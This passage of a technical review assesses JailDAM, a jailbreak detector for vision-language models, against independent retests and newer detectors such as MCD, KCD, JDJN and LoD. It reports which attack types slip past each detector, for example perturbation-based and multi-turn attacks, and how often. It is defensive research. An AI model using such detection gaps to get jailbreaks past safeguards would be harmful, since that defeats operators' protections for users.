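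The defence results have smaller problems. Ten of JailDAM-D's twelve recall figures don't correspond to a whole number of attacks, so they might be averages over several runs. The text mentions only one of AdaShield-A's two wins and reports that win with the perfect score from the other. It also attributes AdaShield-S's worst precision to CogVLM, but in the results that figure is for GPT-4o-mini.

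How refusals were counted may favour some defences. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer by looking for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". JailDAM-D and AdaShield-S tell the target model to use almost exactly those words, while FSD only tells it not to assist, so a model that complied by changing the subject could be counted as having answered. The judge could also count too many refusals, because its instructions treat an apology for not seeing anything on a graph as a successful defence.

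JailDAM-D needs a threshold, and Nian and colleagues don't say what it was or how they chose it. If they set it using harmless training inputs, the F1 scores are a fair estimate of its performance on this kind of data. If they picked the value that worked best on the test attacks, the scores are too high. The AUROC results aren't affected, because AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold.

### Speed

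Training JailDAM took 15 minutes, compared with about two hours for AdaShield-A and much longer for VLGuard and LlavaGuard. FSD, AdaShield-S, HiddenDetect and JailGuard need no training. JailDAM checked each input about 60 times faster than VLGuard, the next-fastest method. This speed difference is plausible because JailDAM runs only CLIP and a small network, while the other methods run a model with billions of parameters.

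Users would notice much less of a difference, because the target model still has to answer each harmless request that JailDAM passes, and answering takes most of the time. In the defence test, JailDAM-D was about 1.2 seconds slower per input than AdaShield-S, which has no separate detector. Nian and colleagues suggest this may be because the target models wrote answers of different lengths. The speed matters more to an operator that screens many requests, since it could run JailDAM on cheap hardware and block some attacks before they reach the more expensive model.

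### One source of harmless inputs

JailDAM is a one-class detector. If it was trained on one part of MM-Vet-v2 and the harmless test inputs came from another part, it could score well just by recognising MM-Vet questions. A detector that gave every MM-Vet question a score of 0.1 and everything else 0.9 would get a perfect AUROC of 1 in this test. If the harmless inputs were holiday photographs instead, its AUROC would be 0.5, because the photographs would get the same score as the attacks.

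JailDAM is surely better than that, since its features compare inputs with unsafe concepts. But we can't tell from the test how much of its score comes from those concepts and how much from differences in style. FigStep's numbered lists and MM-SafetyBench's repeated phrasings differ from MM-Vet in ways unrelated to harm. The other methods weren't trained on MM-Vet questions, so they had no comparable advantage.

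MM-Vet's harmless inputs are also easy for a detector to handle, because its questions test general skills and few come close to a forbidden topic. Harder cases would include a nurse's question about a photographed pill bottle or a teacher's question about a propaganda poster. A harmless copy of FigStep, with headings such as "Steps to bake bread" above the same empty list, would show whether JailDAM reacts to the request or to the layout.

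A better experiment would train the detector on one harmless dataset and test it on others. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which introduced another detector, LoD, partly did this by repeating its tests with a second set of harmless inputs.

Testing more harmless inputs would also make the estimated false-alarm rate more precise. One false alarm among 104 harmless inputs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 5%. A service with a million harmless requests a day could therefore have anywhere from a few hundred to 50,000 false alarms daily.

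## What other research groups found, and how newer detectors compare

Two groups retested JailDAM in 2026. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) added harmless inputs from sources unlike JailDAM's training data, and JailDAM mistook many of them for attacks. *From “Sure” to “Sorry”* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that JailDAM catches most structure-based attacks but only about a third of perturbation-based ones. Both groups were introducing their own detectors, so neither was a neutral evaluator.

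### Harmless inputs from unfamiliar sources

Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM's autoencoder on 80% of the MM-Vet questions, then tested it on the other 20% and on attacks from MM-SafetyBench. Next, they kept the same autoencoder and added two kinds of harmless input to the test: questions about radiology images from the VQA-RAD dataset, and text-only instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training chat models.

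| Harmless inputs in the test | AUROC | Precision | Recall (TPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet only | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| MM-Vet, medical images and text instructions | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.945 |

These figures work out to about 5 false alarms per 100 attacks in the first case and 72 in the second. Part of the increase comes from having more harmless inputs in the test, but that alone wouldn't lower the AUROC, which fell by 0.21.

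Hua and colleagues seem to have used a higher threshold in the second test, because JailDAM's recall fell slightly even though the autoencoder was the same and the attacks apparently were too. If so, an operator who kept the original threshold would have seen at least as many false alarms, and possibly more.

The medical images caused most of the trouble. Their average reconstruction error was 0.166, compared with 0.158 for attacks and 0.099 for MM-Vet questions, so the average medical image looked slightly more suspicious than the average attack. The text instructions had low reconstruction errors.

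Hua and colleagues blame the one-class design, which measures how unfamiliar an input is rather than how harmful it is. The autoencoder had learned to reconstruct the features of everyday pictures, so it did badly on scans.

The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. Health consultation is one of the thirteen forbidden categories in JailDAM's policy list, so a chest X-ray may score highly because it resembles concepts in the memory bank. Testing pictures that are unfamiliar but far from any forbidden topic, such as satellite images of farmland, would help separate the two explanations.

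### Simple detectors also pass the original test

Hua and colleagues also tried much simpler one-class detectors on JailDAM's original test. The best one turns each input into a vector z and measures its Mahalanobis distance from the harmless training inputs:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the average harmless vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how harmless vectors vary around μ. A deviation of a given size from μ counts more in directions where harmless vectors vary little.

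This detector, trained only on MM-Vet-v2 questions, used activations from the middle of LLaVA and had an overall AUROC of 0.994, compared with JailDAM's 0.955. The comparison isn't quite even, because the detector uses the target model's internals and JailDAM doesn't.

A second version avoids that problem by taking its vectors from FLAVA, a general-purpose encoder for images and text. It has no access to the target model and no list of unsafe concepts. It measures only how far an input lies from MM-Vet questions, yet it scored 0.977. This strongly suggests that a detector can do well on the original test just by recognising where the harmless inputs came from. It doesn't prove that JailDAM does so, but it makes JailDAM's 0.955 poor evidence that the concept memory works.

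### A harder benchmark

Hua and colleagues built a more demanding test by combining 1,000 harmless inputs with 900 attacks from several sources. The harmless inputs included 450 questions about photographs taken by blind people and 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. Training and test inputs came from different datasets, except that both included JailBreakV-28K attacks. Of those, the FigStep-style attacks appeared only in the test.

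The table shows the results for JailDAM and three other earlier detectors, with LLaVA as the target model. The last column assumes that 1% of inputs are attacks.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% | 1 in 22 |
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% | 1 in 39 |
| JailGuard | 0.778 | 86.0% | 35.3% | 1 in 42 |
| GradSafe | 0.754 | 96.9% | 64.9% | 1 in 67 |

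The last column assumes that 100 of every 10,000 inputs are attacks. JailDAM would flag about 71 of the attacks and 27.1% of the 9,900 harmless inputs, or about 2,683, so only one flag in 39 would be right. For half the flags to be right at the same TPR, the FPR would have to be about 0.7%.

With its current error rates, JailDAM-D would refuse more than a quarter of legitimate requests. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but JailDAM already misses 29% of attacks and would then miss more. It might still be useful for choosing which inputs a slower, more accurate detector should check, though it would flag many of them.

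Other detectors also flag too many harmless inputs. GradSafe and JailGuard both had higher false positive rates than JailDAM on LLaVA, and all three of the other detectors did on the newer Qwen2.5-VL. JailDAM had the second-highest AUROC of the four detectors on each of the study's three target models.

### How fair were the reruns?

Hua and colleagues report two sets of JailDAM results that seem to come from different versions of the detector, and it isn't clear that either version is the full system Nian and colleagues designed.

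Hua and colleagues probably tested something like JailDAM with a frozen memory. For their test with medical images, they describe an autoencoder that rebuilds attention features, as in the original, but don't mention updates to the memory. Their AUROC of 0.913 on MM-SafetyBench is also closer to the 0.904 that the original paper reports for a frozen memory than to the 0.947 it reports with adaptation.

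The errors are oddly large, though. With 520 concepts, a network that always output zeros would have a mean squared error of at most 0.002, because the text features and the image features each add up to one. The average error of 0.099 on familiar inputs must therefore come from a different way of adding up the error, from far fewer concepts, or from different features.

The "original" JailDAM tested on the harder benchmark is a simpler detector. Hua and colleagues joined the CLIP vectors of the text and the image into one list of 1,536 numbers and trained an autoencoder to rebuild it. Their description includes no memory bank, adaptation or unsafe concepts, and the concepts are JailDAM's main source of knowledge about harm. The AUROC of 0.789 and the FPR of 27.1% therefore reflect the performance of autoencoders on CLIP vectors more than that of JailDAM.

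The benchmark's inputs also differ greatly from those JailDAM was designed for. Of the 1,900 inputs, 1,100 are text-only and another 200 are attacks with altered pixels. Only 150 of the 900 attacks are FigStep-type. Hua and colleagues reasonably reply that people send plain text to VLMs, so a detector has to handle it. But a developer could use a separate text filter for those requests and keep JailDAM for images.

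The medical test is the better evidence against JailDAM, because it changed only the harmless inputs and apparently kept the attention features. Adaptation might have changed the result, but not necessarily for the better, since the medical images could have triggered updates too. Training on more varied harmless data is a more promising remedy, although 1,000 harmless inputs from three datasets didn't prevent a high false positive rate in the simplified version.

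### Adding a second autoencoder

To test their explanation, Hua and colleagues built JailDAM-RCS, which adds a second autoencoder trained on harmful inputs. The new score is

s(x) = E_harmless(x) − E_harmful(x)

where each E is one autoencoder's reconstruction error. Suppose a medical scan has an error of 0.17 on the first autoencoder and 0.16 on the second. It is unfamiliar to both, so its score is only 0.01. An attack with errors of 0.16 and 0.06 scores 0.10. The original detector would have ranked the scan as more suspicious than the attack.

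The second autoencoder raised the AUROC on the harder benchmark from 0.789 to 0.915. That fits the explanation, but the FPR at the chosen threshold fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%. Most of the improvement there was in the TPR, which rose from 70.6% to 93.4%. At the new rates, about one flag in 27 would be correct if 1% of inputs were attacks.

The change also removes one of JailDAM's main advantages, because the second autoencoder needs harmful training data, in this case 1,000 examples. But JailDAM-RCS still needs no access to the target model, and on LLaVA it scored slightly higher than HiddenDetect, which does need access. This may be the most useful result in the study for a developer who relies on someone else's model and can collect examples of attacks.

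### Which attacks JailDAM catches

Gan and colleagues compared JailDAM with six other existing methods on three kinds of attack, using only attacks that had succeeded against the target model. The perturbation-based attacks came from the JAMLLM method. They allowed each detection method to flag at most 5% of harmless MM-Vet questions and measured the share of attacks it caught.

| Share of attacks caught | JailBreakV-28K | FigStep | JAMLLM |
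|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, attacks on LLaVA | 91.3% | 92.6% | 34.2% |
| JailDAM, attacks on Janus-Pro | 91.7% | 93.2% | 43.3% |
| Best other existing method, LLaVA | 86.2% | 78.6% | 76.6% |
| Best other existing method, Janus-Pro | 84.4% | 81.2% | 76.3% |

JailDAM beat all six on JailBreakV-28K and FigStep with both target models. This is the best independent evidence in its favour, and it supports the original claim that JailDAM detects structure-based attacks well.

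JailDAM's low scores on JAMLLM are expected from its design, since the altered images still look like ordinary pictures. It caught a third of these attacks, probably from the accompanying text. CIDER, an earlier detector that also uses image and text embeddings, had almost the opposite results on LLaVA, catching 76.6% of JAMLLM attacks but only 1% of FigStep attacks. A developer could run both, but the combined false positive rate could approach 10%.

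These results don't resolve the objection about unfamiliar inputs, because the harmless data was again MM-Vet. Gan and colleagues tested their own detector on several other harmless datasets but didn't report JailDAM's false alarms on them. They also tested two more target models, Qwen2-VL and MiniGPT-4, but left JailDAM out of those comparisons.

### Detectors that read the target model

The newer detectors use the target model's own activations instead of CLIP, as NEARSIDE and HiddenDetect do. Those activations may contain traces of the harmful request even when a jailbreak changes the model's answer.

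**MCD and KCD**, by Hua and colleagues, compare an input with both harmless and harmful examples. Hua and colleagues chose a layer using pairs of nearly identical prompts, such as one about sniping deals on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there, and the middle layers separated these pairs best. A small network then compresses the activations from about 4,096 numbers to 256, keeping harmless and harmful examples apart. MCD subtracts the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest harmful dataset from the distance to the nearest harmless one. KCD does the same with the distances to the 50th-nearest harmful and harmless examples.

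On the harder benchmark with LLaVA, MCD reached an AUROC of 0.986 and KCD reached 0.977. Their average false positive rates (FPRs) were still 15.2% and 10.1%, so if 1% of inputs were attacks, about one in 16 of MCD's flags and one in 12 of KCD's would be correct. KCD's FPR varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and an FPR of 1.7% in the best run.

**JDJN**, by Gan and colleagues, looks for the neurons that allow a jailbreak to succeed. For each layer, it learns a mask m, with one value between 0 and 1 per neuron, that solves

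minimise λ‖m‖₁ + L(m, "Sorry")

The second term is small when turning down the masked neurons makes the model begin its answer with "Sorry" instead of "Sure". The first term penalises large masks, so the method keeps only the neurons that matter most, typically under 2%. JDJN reads these neurons in every third or fifth layer and passes their activations to a linear classifier.

After training on JailBreakV-28K attacks, JDJN caught 99.7% of held-out attacks from that collection on LLaVA, all the FigStep attacks and 94.2% of the JAMLLM attacks. JailBreakV-28K contains some FigStep attacks, so FigStep wasn't really new to JDJN. When trained only on FigStep, JDJN caught 73.2% of JailBreakV-28K attacks and 52.4% of JAMLLM attacks. JailDAM caught 91.3% of the JailBreakV-28K attacks without training on any attacks.

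*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents **LoD**, the method most similar to JailDAM. Both use the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on harmless inputs, but LoD's autoencoder takes different features. A linear classifier at each layer of the vision-language model estimates the probability that the model represents the input as unsafe, and the autoencoder learns how these probabilities usually change from layer to layer. Jailbreaks tend to produce lower probabilities than plain harmful requests, but higher ones than harmless requests.

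Across six attacks, LoD's average AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.984, depending on the target model. Its worst single result was 0.880. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, an earlier version of the same work from October 2025, reported a higher average of 0.9999 over five attacks on every model. Neither version includes JailDAM in its main comparison.

LoD is some evidence against the argument that one-class detection is the problem. Its autoencoder trained on harmless questions from GQA and still separated attacks from harmless questions in a different dataset, MM-Vet-v2. An unfamiliar picture can have an ordinary safety pattern, so using features about safety may matter more than whether the autoencoder has seen harmful data. But LoD's classifiers trained on harmful requests, and a test with medical images would be a more direct comparison.

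The results in the table come from different tests, so they don't give a ranking.

| Detector | What it scores | Access to the target model | Training data | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | Reconstruction error on similarities to unsafe concepts | None | Harmless inputs, plus a concept list from GPT-4o | AUROC 0.706 with unfamiliar harmless inputs; caught 91–93% of JailBreakV-28K and FigStep attacks and 34–43% of JAMLLM attacks |
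| MCD and KCD | Distance from harmless examples minus distance from harmful ones | Activations | 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful inputs, including jailbreaks | AUROC 0.986 and 0.977 on the harder benchmark with LLaVA |
| JDJN | Activity of neurons linked to successful jailbreaks | Activations, and gradients for training | A few hundred successful jailbreaks and harmless inputs | Caught 94–100% of attacks on LLaVA and 85–100% on Janus-Pro after training on JailBreakV-28K |
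| LoD | Reconstruction error on each layer's estimate of danger | Activations | 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful requests, plus 320 safe inputs | Average AUROC 0.971–0.984 over six attacks |

### What the newer detectors cost

All four newer detectors need white-box access, and developers have to fit them separately to each target model, whereas one copy of JailDAM can serve many.

For a company that runs its own model, the extra computation is small. MCD and KCD add about 4% to 6% to the time LLaVA takes to process an input before it starts writing an answer. Liang and colleagues measured 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input for LoD. JDJN took about a second on LLaVA, while the undefended model took 12 seconds to write a full answer.

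The newer detectors have weaknesses too. MCD and KCD failed on multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Without examples of such attacks, their accuracy on them was as low as 11%. Five to ten examples improved it greatly, so the weakness is easy to fix once someone has noticed the attack.

On LLaVA, JDJN flagged at most 2.2% of inputs from five ordinary harmless datasets, but it flagged 17% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 39% of those in OR-Bench, both of which contain prompts that only sound harmful. Gan and colleagues argue that the last two datasets are stress tests and don't represent typical use, which is fair for most users, though a historian or a security researcher might disagree. JDJN's low rates also depended on its harmless training data. When Gan and colleagues replaced MM-Vet in that data with the multiple-choice questions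 of MM-Bench, the FPR on ordinary text prompts rose from 1.9% to 34.6%.

JailDAM's other distinctive idea, a memory that changes during use, has a counterpart for text-only models. *SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) keeps one memory of known attack patterns and another of rules refined from past detection failures, and updates both without retraining the model. It also generates harder variants of attacks to strengthen the memories. Known failures give SafetyMem a clearer signal than JailDAM's unlabelled inputs, but someone or something must first recognise that a detection failed.
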